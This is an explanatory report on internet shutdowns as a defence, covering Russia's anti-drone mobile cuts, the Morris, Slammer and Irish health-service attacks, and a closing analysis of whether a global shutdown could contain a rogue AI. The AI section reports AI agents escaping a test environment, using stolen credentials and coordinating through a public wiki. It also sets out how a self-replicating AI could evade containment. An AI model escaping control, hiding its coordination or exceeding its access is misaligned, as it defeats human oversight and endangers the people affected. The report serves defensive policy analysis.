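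How much a cut achieves depends on the type of attack. It could stop a remote pilot from seeing where the drone is going, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) acknowledges that shutdowns can knock drones off course and disrupt their video. A cut would not stop a drone that already has the target's coordinates on board, just as Egypt's shutdown did not stop software that already had its instructions. Depriving Ukraine of telemetry might make a later strike less accurate, but comparing attacks on days with and without a cut would not reveal that benefit.

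In RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), land warfare expert Bob Tollast says many Ukrainian drones have several methods of navigation, including GPS, to reduce the effect of outages. Satellite jamming had already given designers a reason to add alternatives, so the shutdowns may not be why they did. Tollast calls the tactic desperate because Russia is accepting growing economic losses and disruption to civilian life. He adds that Russia must black out large areas to keep drones off the mobile network. The public evidence suggests that shutdowns are useful against remotely piloted attacks but have at most a modest effect on the long-range campaign.

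### Are the cuts also a rehearsal for censorship?

Critics argue that drones are partly or mainly a pretext. In the summer of 2025, shutdowns were less frequent in the Belgorod region, on the Ukrainian border, than in Yakutia, more than 5,000 kilometres from the fighting. Distance alone is weak evidence of a pretext, because the Spiderweb attack hit an airbase in Siberia. But Na Svyazi found cuts in regions that had never declared a drone threat. The Insider also found that operators in the same region often lost service one after another over several days. This looks more like equipment testing than drone defence, because a drone could use whichever operator was still working.

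OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) interprets the cuts as trials for a national whitelist that would keep Russians away from independent news and make protests harder to organise. Other measures are consistent with this: the authorities began restricting Telegram in February 2026, blocked WhatsApp and promoted MAX, a domestic messaging app that OSW describes as a surveillance tool. OSW also reports that they slowed fibre-optic broadband in St Petersburg, although drones in flight cannot use it. Officials also cited the recruitment of saboteurs through social media, which could explain restrictions on fixed lines, but only as a way to control what people read and write.

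Russia may also have run earlier trials. A brief by ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, describes shutdowns in the North Caucasus as a testing ground for measures that Russia later used in its central regions. Dmitry Gudkov, a former member of parliament quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone attacks are causing blackouts and shutdowns for Russian mobile internet*, says the authorities are getting society used to life without the internet so that they can cut it during protests.

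Most home broadband kept working during the cuts, which is evidence against censorship as the only aim. Russians who lost mobile data could still read the same sites over Wi-Fi. A government worried about drones would have reason to leave that route open, but one that mainly wanted to suppress news would have little. Regional officials may also have a political motive, since they face more blame for a burning refinery than for a day without mobile internet. Internet freedom advocates quoted in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) suggest that some of these officials order broad cuts to show the Kremlin that they are doing something about drones.

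Officials can have more than one motive for the cuts, and they have widened their use. For two international summits in October 2026, the digital ministry announced daytime cuts inside Moscow's Third Ring Road, citing the meetings' security, according to Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026). Drones probably explain why the cuts began and why they fell mainly on mobile networks. But whatever officials first intended, the filters and whitelist also let the state restrict what people can reach online in a political crisis.

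### What the cuts cost

Top10VPN's estimate of $11.9 billion for Russia in 2025 includes much more than the anti-drone cuts. About $3.73 billion comes from the "16 KB Curtain", a form of throttling that let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many Western-hosted websites load. The remaining $8.2 billion or so still overstates the cost of the mobile cuts because it includes other restrictions. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports that Top10VPN also counted 37,166 hours of disruption and 146 million people affected in Russia. Top10VPN counts overlapping disruptions separately, so the hours do not measure how long a typical Russian was offline.

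Estimates from within Russia are lower. TechRadar cites monitoring groups' estimate of 26 billion roubles ($290 million) for July 2025, when Na Svyazi's count peaked. At that rate, the seven months from June to December would have cost about $2 billion, a quarter of what remains of Top10VPN's total. For the March 2026 cuts in Moscow, OSW and Human Rights Watch cite business losses of about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day, which would be almost $240 million over 19 days. OSW thinks the true cost could be several times higher because companies also had to pay to adapt, which was hardest for small firms.

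Card terminals and cash machines that relied on mobile data stopped working, so people went back to cash. Taxi apps and online maps failed too. A mother in Rostov-on-Don told the New York Times that her daughter's transport card failed on the bus, and that she sometimes had to send the fare to the driver's phone. A diabetic child's glucose sensor may still send readings to the child's phone by Bluetooth, but the phone cannot alert a parent elsewhere without mobile data or Wi-Fi.

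Organisations have bought landline phones to cope with the shutdowns. State purchases tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026), and the head of Rostelecom, the largest fixed-line company, urged people to keep a landline at home "like a fire extinguisher". CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell in the first half of the year, by 40% in some regions.

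The political cost is harder to see. Levada Center polls put President Vladimir Putin's approval at 86% in May 2025 and 85% in December. The share of Russians who thought the country was moving in the right direction fell from 67% in December to 55% in April 2026, but Russian Election Monitor points out that prices, taxes and war fatigue also contributed. Some people protested. In March 2026, authorities in at least 40 cities refused permission for rallies against the restrictions, with excuses that included snow and tree inspections, and police detained at least 14 people in Moscow.

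The cuts can also leave people without warning of the attacks they are meant to prevent. When drones struck the Kupol plant in Izhevsk in 2025, no siren sounded, and residents could not read warnings on Telegram because mobile internet was down. Three people died and 35 were injured. Na Svyazi argued that the cut had failed to divert the drones and that a timely warning could have saved the victims. An earlier warning would have given people a chance to take shelter, as in Myanmar, but nobody can know how many would have reached it.

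The whitelist only partly solves this problem. It includes the emergency ministry's app, but Darbinyan told Antoniuk that the app's notifications may fail because they pass through Google systems that are not on the list. Text alerts don't need mobile data, but people in 32 regions told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the alerts did not come for every attack or sometimes came too late. Sirens don't require a phone, but the authorities often leave them off. The newspaper estimated that at least 36 civilians in Russia and occupied Crimea died in the summer of 2026 in strikes where no siren sounded.

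## Disconnecting networks to stop self-spreading software: 1988, 2003 and 2021

A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, needs a network to reach new machines. Network isolation, in which operators disconnect their own machines, should therefore work better against worms than shutdowns do against most other targets, such as long-range drones, which can fly without a mobile connection. Administrators across the United States tried it in November 1988, within hours of the internet's first large outbreak. The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for anyone to try it in time. In May 2021 Ireland's health service switched off all its systems to contain a ransomware attack, and restoring them took more than four months.

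### How the Morris worm spread

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet linked about 60,000 computers. It could infect only two types, Sun-3 and VAX machines running versions of the Unix operating system from Berkeley. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes how each infection worked:

1. The worm searched an infected computer's files for the names and addresses of other computers.
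2. It tried to enter each of them through a flaw in the mail program or in "finger", a program for looking up users. It also guessed passwords and took advantage of lists of trusted machines, which could log in without one.
3. Once in, it sent 99 lines of code, which the new victim compiled (turned into a working program) and ran.
4. This small program fetched the rest of the worm from the first computer, and the new copy began its own search.

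The worm did harm by overloading computers and had no instructions to damage files. The overload occurred because the worm kept infecting machines that already had a copy. Morris had included a check that made surplus copies quit, but one copy in seven skipped it, and the others quit only after a long round of password guessing. A gateway machine at the University of Utah reached a load of 100 within about an hour of infection, compared with a normal load below 10 for such a machine.

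### Who disconnected, and what they missed

Each site decided for itself whether to disconnect, because no organisation managed the internet as a whole. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that analysed the worm, record some of the disconnections in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The MIT Media Lab disconnected at 11:40 pm on the first night, was back by 3 am, and went offline again from late Thursday morning until Friday afternoon. Boston University cut its external links. At 11:30 am on Thursday, the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail gateways between Arpanet, a research network, and Milnet, its unclassified military counterpart, for almost 24 hours. When they closed, the worm had been spreading for more than 18 hours and had long since infected the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory.

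Many sites shut down their mail service first, because they had seen the worm arrive through the mail program. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because it blocked warnings and repairs while the worm could still get in by other routes. Some of these sites also relayed mail to others, which then lost their warnings too.

One delayed message could have helped a great deal. Andy Sudduth, a Harvard programmer whom Morris had phoned, posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am on Thursday with three steps for stopping the worm, including repairing or switching off finger, a route of attack that nobody described publicly until that evening. The warning was held up at a mail relay that was probably offline for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at 20 hours, but the dates and time zones stamped on the message give almost 47. It reached MIT on Saturday morning, after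 the crisis had ended.

Disconnection was only one cause of the confusion. A Berkeley researcher worked out the finger attack at about 8 am on Thursday, but colleagues did not read his email for more than 12 hours. A mail error kept Purdue University's explanation from leaving the campus, and new repairs from Berkeley arrived corrupted. Overloaded computers also delivered mail late. Better-connected sites would have received some of the advice sooner but would still have had trouble working out which repairs they needed.

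The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that disconnection was effective in the short run but impeded communication about repairs. Many sites disconnected all but one or two computers, which they used to exchange information and study the worm without exposing the rest.

Eichin and Rochlis compared the defences that administrators tried:

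| Defence | Did it stop the worm? | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting completely | Yes | Often considerable |
| Turning off mail | No | Lost mail locally and at sites further along |
| Repairing the mail program | Only together with other repairs | None for ordinary users |
| Renaming the programs that compile and link code | Yes | Some, but much less than disconnecting |
| Creating a directory called "sh" where the worm wanted to put a file of that name | Yes | None |

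The last two defences worked because the worm had to build itself on each victim's machine. They were as effective as isolation and much less disruptive, but people had to understand the worm first. Berkeley recommended renaming the programs about 13 hours after the release, and Purdue confirmed the directory trick after 28 hours. Anyone who could unplug a cable could isolate a site from the first minute, so the main value of isolation in 1988 was to protect a site until someone found a better defence.

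MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and their teams exchanged findings and code throughout the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt both themselves and the wider community. However, they were defending the choice of their own university, MIT, and both universities had the Unix source code and unusually skilled programmers. A small site without such experts had less to contribute by staying online, although it needed other people's repairs even more.

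Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from reporters who took an estimate that 10% of MIT's 2,000 computers were infected and applied that percentage to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10% was a pure guess. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 and the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO reports that two laboratories estimated their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, so the lower cost figure is too small if those estimates are right.

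### Slammer: ten minutes to infect the internet

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 GMT on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted almost 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour and believe the true number was higher.

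The worm spread fast because it fitted into one packet, the small unit in which computers send data over the internet, and did not wait for replies. An infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, a 2001 worm, first had to open a connection to each address and wait for a response, so it spent most of its time idle.

This difference also affects how operators would have to isolate a network. Egypt's shutdown hindered the Conficker worm by cutting off incoming replies, but that would not have contained Slammer, which needed only a single outgoing packet. Withdrawing a network's routes would have protected the machines inside it from outside infection, but to contain an outbreak that had started inside, operators would also have had to block outgoing traffic.

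*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the same team's first analysis, estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red's doubling time was about 37 minutes. The table shows what those rates imply if people take a minute, ten minutes or an hour to respond. The Code Red figures assume that its early growth rate continues.

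| Time before anyone acts | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2% more infected machines | About 130 times as many |
| 10 minutes | 21% more | Over 90% of vulnerable machines infected |
| 1 hour | About three times as many | Almost all vulnerable machines infected |

An hour's discussion of Code Red could still have led to a useful decision, but an hour after Slammer's release there was almost nothing left to protect. To limit Slammer to 1% of the machines it eventually reached (about 750), operators would have had to stop it within roughly 80 seconds, assuming it started on one computer and kept doubling at its early rate. Even after receiving their orders, Egypt's providers took about 20 minutes to withdraw most of the country's routes.

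Within an hour, administrators at many sites had set their routers and firewalls to discard packets addressed to port 1434. A port number identifies which program on a computer should receive a packet. Few people needed port 1434 for anything important, so the filter blocked the worm and almost nothing else, and email and websites kept working.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the filtering did nothing to limit the spread, because it began long after Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine. But it still reduced the damage, even an hour late. Slammer did harm by flooding networks with copies of itself, and discarding the packets freed the connections for other traffic. The worm carried no instructions to destroy data, but the flood disrupted cash machines and flights and interfered with data entry at an emergency call centre in Washington state.

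Operators were lucky that the worm used such an obscure port, because filtering the ports used for websites or DNS would have blocked a large share of legitimate traffic. Moore and colleagues warn that such a block could have done more harm than the worm. They also describe a harder case, in which a worm infects every vulnerable machine in ten minutes and then stops transmitting. Administrators might need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

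Moore and colleagues argue that defences against such worms must be automatic. About two weeks after the outbreak, Bradner (2003) reported much discussion of this idea but cited earlier research suggesting that even automatic systems would struggle to react fast enough. A worm could also spread faster than Slammer. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 simulation in which a worm with a prepared list of targets reached 95% of a million vulnerable computers in 510 milliseconds. Such a list would be hard to compile, because the attacker would have to find all those machines beforehand without alerting anyone.

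Automation also removes the chance for a person to catch a mistake. A system that cuts connections within seconds would have to act on traffic patterns, and a sudden rush of ordinary users can look like an attack. A false alarm would do more harm if the cut were wider. Blocking one little-used port by mistake would inconvenience few people, but disconnecting a hospital or a country could endanger lives.

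### Ireland's health service switches everything off

In 2021 the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, had more than 70,000 devices in about 4,000 locations. On 18 March that year, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email, which let criminals into the network. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that the attackers spent eight weeks inside. They took over servers and powerful user accounts, stole data and moved into several hospitals' systems.

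The HSE missed several warnings. A hospital reported malicious activity to the HSE on 12 May, and the next day the HSE's antivirus provider emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. At 1 am on 14 May the attackers ran Conti, a program that encrypts files so their owners cannot open them without a key. They demanded almost $20 million, which the HSE refused to pay.

Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50 am. The HSE then switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national healthcare network from the internet. Slammer had spread by itself, but people were directing the Conti attack from outside, so disconnecting the network removed their access. PwC does not estimate how many more machines they would otherwise have encrypted, and they had already stolen the data by then. Following up the earlier warnings would have mattered much more than a faster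 decision that morning, because the HSE took eight weeks to recognise the attack and only hours to decide on the shutdown.

Ireland's public spending watchdog, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that two organisations linked to the HSE, the Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, spotted suspicious activity and prevented widespread encryption of their networks. The department still switched off some services on 14 May while it checked its systems, but had email back within six days.

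The HSE's shutdown took down patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, email and networked phones at once, whether or not the attackers had encrypted them. Staff turned to mobile phones, fax machines and paper. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but doctors could not look up earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. O'Grady, in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*, reports that the laboratory that screens Ireland's newborns for disease lost its computer system because it was connected to the same network.

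Radiotherapy stopped in all five public centres for the first few days. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains that radiotherapy departments are especially vulnerable because they store large sets of images and treatment plans electronically and often keep no paper records. The HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. A country with a smaller private sector, or where every hospital had gone offline at once, would not have had that option.

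The harm that the shutdown did is difficult to separate from the harm that the encryption would have done anyway. Partial evidence comes from some hospitals whose own systems were mostly intact after the attack. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that their main problems came from losing access to the HSE's national systems. For those hospitals, the shutdown did more immediate harm than the malicious software. But they might have fared worse if the HSE had left the network on and the attackers had reached them.

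*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* describes a similar pattern in England in 2017. WannaCry infected 34 hospital organisations. Another 46 had disruption without being infected, because they either took preventive action or shared systems with infected organisations. A researcher stopped the spread that same evening by activating a "kill switch" in the program. Hospitals still had another week of cancelled appointments and paper notes, because stopping new infections did not repair the machines WannaCry had already encrypted.

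### Four months of recovery

The HSE's recovery was slow even though the attackers unexpectedly posted a link on 20 May to a key that would decrypt the files. The HSE's security contractor checked the key and built a safer tool, which staff then had to install on every affected device. Without the key, the HSE would have had to rebuild its systems mainly from disks and tapes. PwC thinks it highly likely that this would have taken considerably longer and lost a significant amount of data.

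| Date | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2021 | Work begins | Work begins |
| 14 June | About 47% | About 51% |
| 21 September | 100% | 1,075 of 1,087 |

The whole process took 130 days. The Comptroller and Auditor General compares this with an average of 70 days to contain a data breach in a survey of 550 organisations, though few of them would have had a network as large as a national health service's. The HSE made the delay worse by not preparing a list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most urgent ones.

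The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021: €37 million on running costs and €14 million on equipment and other investment. This leaves out costs at the independently run hospitals and the hours staff spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. Nobody has calculated the full cost, or the shutdown's share of it. The HSE also drew up a seven-year security programme costing almost €657 million, but that should not count as a cost of the attack, since much of the old equipment needed replacing anyway.

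### Containment is not removal

Isolation stops malicious software from reaching new machines but leaves it on the machines it has already infected. RAND, an American research institute, draws the same distinction about a global internet shutdown. Removing the software requires deleting or disabling every copy and then fixing the flaw that let it in, because a clean machine with the same flaw can be reinfected as soon as it reconnects.

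On Thursday afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the Morris worm had reinfected computers on which they had already repaired the mail program, because the finger service was still open to attack. At MIT's Statistics Center, staff kept removing the worm from their machines, only for it to return from others on the same local network. They needed to separate the machines from each other, or repair all of them before reconnecting any, because cutting the centre off from the outside world would not have stopped the worm from spreading inside it.

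A worm as fast as Slammer would leave even less room for error. Suppose operators disconnected every network after it had infected 75,000 machines, cleaned 99.9% of them, but did not repair the flaw. After reconnection, the remaining 75 infected machines would need only ten doublings to infect 75,000 again. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, the worm could undo weeks of offline cleaning in less than a minute and a half. If operators also repaired 99% of the vulnerable machines, a worm that searched at random would find new machines to infect far more slowly, and operators would have time to track down the remaining copies.

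Operators therefore need a way to distribute repairs without the network they usually use to do it. In 1988 they could make do with phone calls because only a few thousand people administered the internet's computers. In a larger shutdown, they would need either a trusted connection that stayed open or repairs that organisations had stored in advance. The worm could also spread through an open connection, so operators would have to restrict what passed through it.

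The Irish health service reduced this risk by reconnecting in stages. Its contractor first checked each hospital where the attackers had been active for signs that they were still there. The hospital then passed through three "gateways":

- At the first, it got its internal systems back but had no internet access.
- At the second, it could use the internet for specific purposes.
- At the third, it returned to normal use.

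Some hospitals completed all three stages at once, while others had to wait between them, and the last finished on 10 September. Each stage limited what the attackers could do if the checks had missed something, but the process left doctors without some of their usual systems for several more weeks.

After the Morris worm, each site had to decide for itself when it was safe to reconnect. Most computers were back online by 8 November, six days after the release. Some sites were still disconnected more than three weeks later because they doubted their systems were secure. They had some reason for caution. Spafford reports that monitors were still recording infection attempts in early December, apparently from copies that nobody had removed.

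## Could a global internet shutdown stop a rogue AI?

Unlike a worm, which follows fixed instructions that people can study, a rogue AI could change its methods to get around their defences. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could counter such an AI by shutting down the global internet. Vermeer finds that a shutdown might slow the AI's spread and hinder coordination between its copies, but would probably be incomplete and would not remove existing copies. The people trying to remove them would have to work without the internet.

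### The most extreme case

Vermeer considers only the worst kind of loss of control, in which an AI has spread around the world or is about to. Officials have already established that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the US government's survival. Such an AI might have deep access to important digital and physical systems and might be able to run without human maintenance.

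The paper covers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. It leaves out cutting power to a data centre, isolating part of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the AI, although Vermeer expects such measures to be critical to any overall strategy. Assuming that the US acts alone makes a global shutdown look harder than it would be if governments had agreed on one beforehand. But the paper also assumes that officials already know what they are facing, which makes the decision to shut down the internet look easier.

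No AI has yet caused an emergency of this kind. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, attributed the incident to negligence rather than to a highly capable AI going rogue.

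### Three ways to cut the internet

Egypt's government could disconnect the country by giving orders to a few companies. The closest global equivalent would be for the largest carriers, called Tier 1 networks, to withdraw their BGP announcements all at once. These carriers own infrastructure in several countries and exchange traffic with each other for free. If they all withdrew their routes, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Vermeer lists three assumptions that must hold for this to work against a rogue AI:

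- The US government can take control of nearly all Tier 1 networks around the world simultaneously.
- Those networks can then stop routing traffic quickly.
- The AI cannot set up fast routes of its own through smaller or private networks.

Vermeer doubts the first assumption because most of these carriers are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Speed is also uncertain because each network has its own policies, and monitoring systems would probably try to reverse such a large disruption. The third assumption may be the least realistic, because a highly capable AI might configure new routes through systems it controlled. The US government might at least be able to isolate the United States by ordering American carriers to withdraw their routes.

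Shutting down the Domain Name System may be easier to organise. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even so, the US would have to gain control of all twelve at once.

This option also assumes that other servers could not take over using stored copies of the directory. Vermeer expects most lookups to work at first and fail after about a day, although administrators who had saved the root file could keep them working longer.

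The biggest doubt is whether the AI would need domain names at all. The routes would stay open, so it could contact other machines by their numerical addresses. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". Losing it could therefore disrupt people's use of the internet much more than the AI's.

The third option is to disconnect internet exchange points and submarine cables. This would be the most robust cut if it were feasible, because software cannot restore an unplugged physical link. But there are more than 1,500 exchange points by one count, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disconnecting them all would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

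A smaller operation could still disrupt most traffic, because a few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of it. This would stop the AI only if the connections left were too few or too slow to be useful. Vermeer doubts they would be, because networks within each country, satellite links and the private cables of large companies would remain. Even the loss of every exchange point would probably slow global traffic without stopping it.

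Many of these objections assume a very capable AI, and Vermeer cites no experiment in which an AI rebuilt its routes after a shutdown. A less capable system might depend on ordinary network routes and domain names, as most software does, and a shutdown would then hinder it more. But officials would also have less reason to accept the harm of a global shutdown to stop it.

### An electromagnetic pulse or another AI

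Vermeer compares a shutdown with two other measures. One is detonating nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses that could destroy electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 detonations. Large data centres might survive because their buildings would absorb much of the pulse, but the damage to electricity grids could be enormous. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of an attack. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using pulses worldwide are extremely unlikely ever to arise.

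The other measure is to use AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are still highly speculative. A hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But if developers gave the hunter enough independence to defeat the rogue AI, they might lose control of it too.

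A shutdown could interfere with both kinds of tool, because they need a network to reach the machines where the rogue AI is running. Vermeer suggests deploying the tools first and then using a shutdown to limit further spread, which would partly avoid this problem. Any infected machines that the tools had not reached before the shutdown would be harder to clean.

### What a distributed AI needs the network for

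*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. To do this, the AI must copy its application code, the software environment it runs in, and its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). For a large model, the weights make up most of the data to be copied.

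Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a model copied itself across deliberately vulnerable test machines on three continents. The largest set of weights copied in their tests was about 119 gigabytes, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. The machines needed suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have them.

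Copying is only one of the things for which an AI would need a network:

| Need | Use of the network | Likely effect of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| New copies | Sending very large files to suitable machines | Much slower between sites, but unchanged inside a data centre |
| Coordination | Exchanging short messages | Small unless almost every connection fails |
| Computing power | Finding machines to rent or break into | No access to most new machines, but existing ones keep running |
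| Money | Earning, stealing and paying | Most transactions stop, though a rented server may run until the next bill |
| People | Persuading, hiring or deceiving them | Most contact ends, but people can still act on earlier messages |

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies. He told Ortutay that an AI could arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware, outside its developer's control. It could pay for the service itself, or use servers paid for by customers who might not know it was there. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. A shutdown could stop such an AI from finding more servers, but the ones it already had would keep running.

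John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because today's most capable models need huge data centres, and few places can host them. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Air and colleagues had already shown self-replication in smaller models, which are much easier to host, but only on their own test machines.

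A global shutdown is most useful when a rogue AI could run in many places but has so far reached only a few. If only a few data centres can host the AI, authorities can isolate those and leave the rest of the internet on. If copies already run on thousands of ordinary servers, they will keep running during a global shutdown.

### Copying on a slow connection

A partial shutdown would leave some connections open but slow them down, which would affect large files far more than messages. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, but about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

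The table adds the 119 gigabytes of weights from the tests by Air and colleagues, a short message, and a 2G mobile connection like those in Kashmir in 2020. The times assume nothing else is using the connection.

| Data sent | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 50 kilobits per second (2G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 5.1 years |
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 220 days |
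| A 10-kilobyte message | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

The delay compounds when each copy makes more copies. Suppose a one-terabyte AI starts on one machine and every copy produces another as fast as its connection allows. At the higher speed, it could complete ten rounds of copying in a day, for a total of 1,024 copies. At 10 megabits per second, it would not finish its first new copy until the tenth day. The fast case is an upper limit, because the AI would soon have trouble finding suitable machines.

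A shutdown would do much less to stop coordination, which can take very little data. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a German wiki to coordinate (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*). The agents made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. The programmer Simon Willison turned data collected by outside researchers into a 68-megabyte database (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Even a 2G connection could transmit all of it in about three hours.

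These agents were helping each other with a test and were not trying to escape human control, so the case does not show whether a hostile AI would organise itself. It does show that many agents can work together while exchanging very little data. To stop such coordination, authorities would need to cut almost every connection, which Vermeer considers infeasible. A slow network would still delay joint work that needs more data, such as exchanging large amounts of stolen material.

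A global shutdown also doesn't affect the links inside a data centre. These links can reach 100 gigabits per second, fast enough to copy one terabyte in 80 seconds. An AI that had entered a large data centre before the shutdown could therefore keep spreading inside it, as the Morris worm did at MIT's Statistics Center.

### What a shutdown could gain

The best argument for a shutdown is that it could slow an AI's spread while it still has few copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has begun to operate independently but still depends on a small number of identifiable machines. If authorities cut its connections during that window, they may have to find and remove dozens of copies instead of thousands.

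People might also have longer to react than they did in some worm outbreaks. Slammer's infections doubled within seconds, whereas a one-terabyte AI would take hours to make each copy of itself, even on a fast connection. But those hours help only if someone notices the AI, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

A shutdown could also protect systems the AI had not yet reached, such as power stations, water supplies and hospital networks. It would stop the AI from sending commands to remote machines that held no copy of it.

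Operators can get much of this protection by disconnecting only their own systems, as Ireland's health service did in 2021, so protecting critical infrastructure does not by itself justify a global shutdown. A shutdown is easier to justify if thousands of organisations are in danger at once and many have not yet recognised the threat or have no staff available to disconnect their systems. Large carriers could then protect them.

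Gruetzemacher agrees with Vermeer that a total global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, even if the AI kept spreading in some places. The copying times support this, since a connection that is 100 times slower makes each copy take 100 times as long.

### What defenders would lose

Existing copies of the AI would keep running as long as they had electricity and working hardware. They could still control any equipment on the same local network. If they had agreed on a plan before the shutdown, they could carry it out without further messages, as infected computers in Egypt did.

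Vermeer warns that people would have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet. Security researchers would struggle to compare findings, software companies could not easily send out fixes, and governments would have trouble agreeing on when to reconnect. In 1988, only a few thousand administrators needed to remove a worm, but isolated sites still missed advice about it. Responding to a global AI emergency would involve far more people, most of whom now rely on the internet even for phone calls.

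Defenders, too, could send some short messages over a degraded network. But they would also need to send large software updates and copies of infected systems for analysis, which would be as slow to transfer as the AI's weights. They might not trust the remaining connections, since the AI could be reading or altering their messages.

Delay would also cost people more each day, starting with at least $20.8 billion on the first day by the standard formula. Supplies of food, medicine and fuel would become harder to organise, while an AI that needed no human maintenance could wait. A shutdown would therefore need a plan for using the time it gained.

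Officials would also have to act early, when the evidence might still be weak. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has hinted at AI kill switches, saying that we "always have something to stop them". But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. A global shutdown would disconnect almost everyone, which reduces the need to trace the AI but also makes a shutdown the measure most likely to create a greater hazard.

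Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Officials who wait for certainty could therefore order a shutdown after the time when it would have helped most.

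### Removing the AI before reconnecting

Gruetzemacher, who also reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, proposes a framework for responding to a loss of control. It divides measures against a hostile AI into three classes by how much they disrupt essential infrastructure:

| Class | Extent of disruption | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
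| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Disconnecting networks, shutting down groups of data centres |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting electricity and stopping industrial production |

An internet shutdown falls in Class 1. Gruetzemacher points out that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach and control. An AI that had spread to consumer devices might not depend on such infrastructure.

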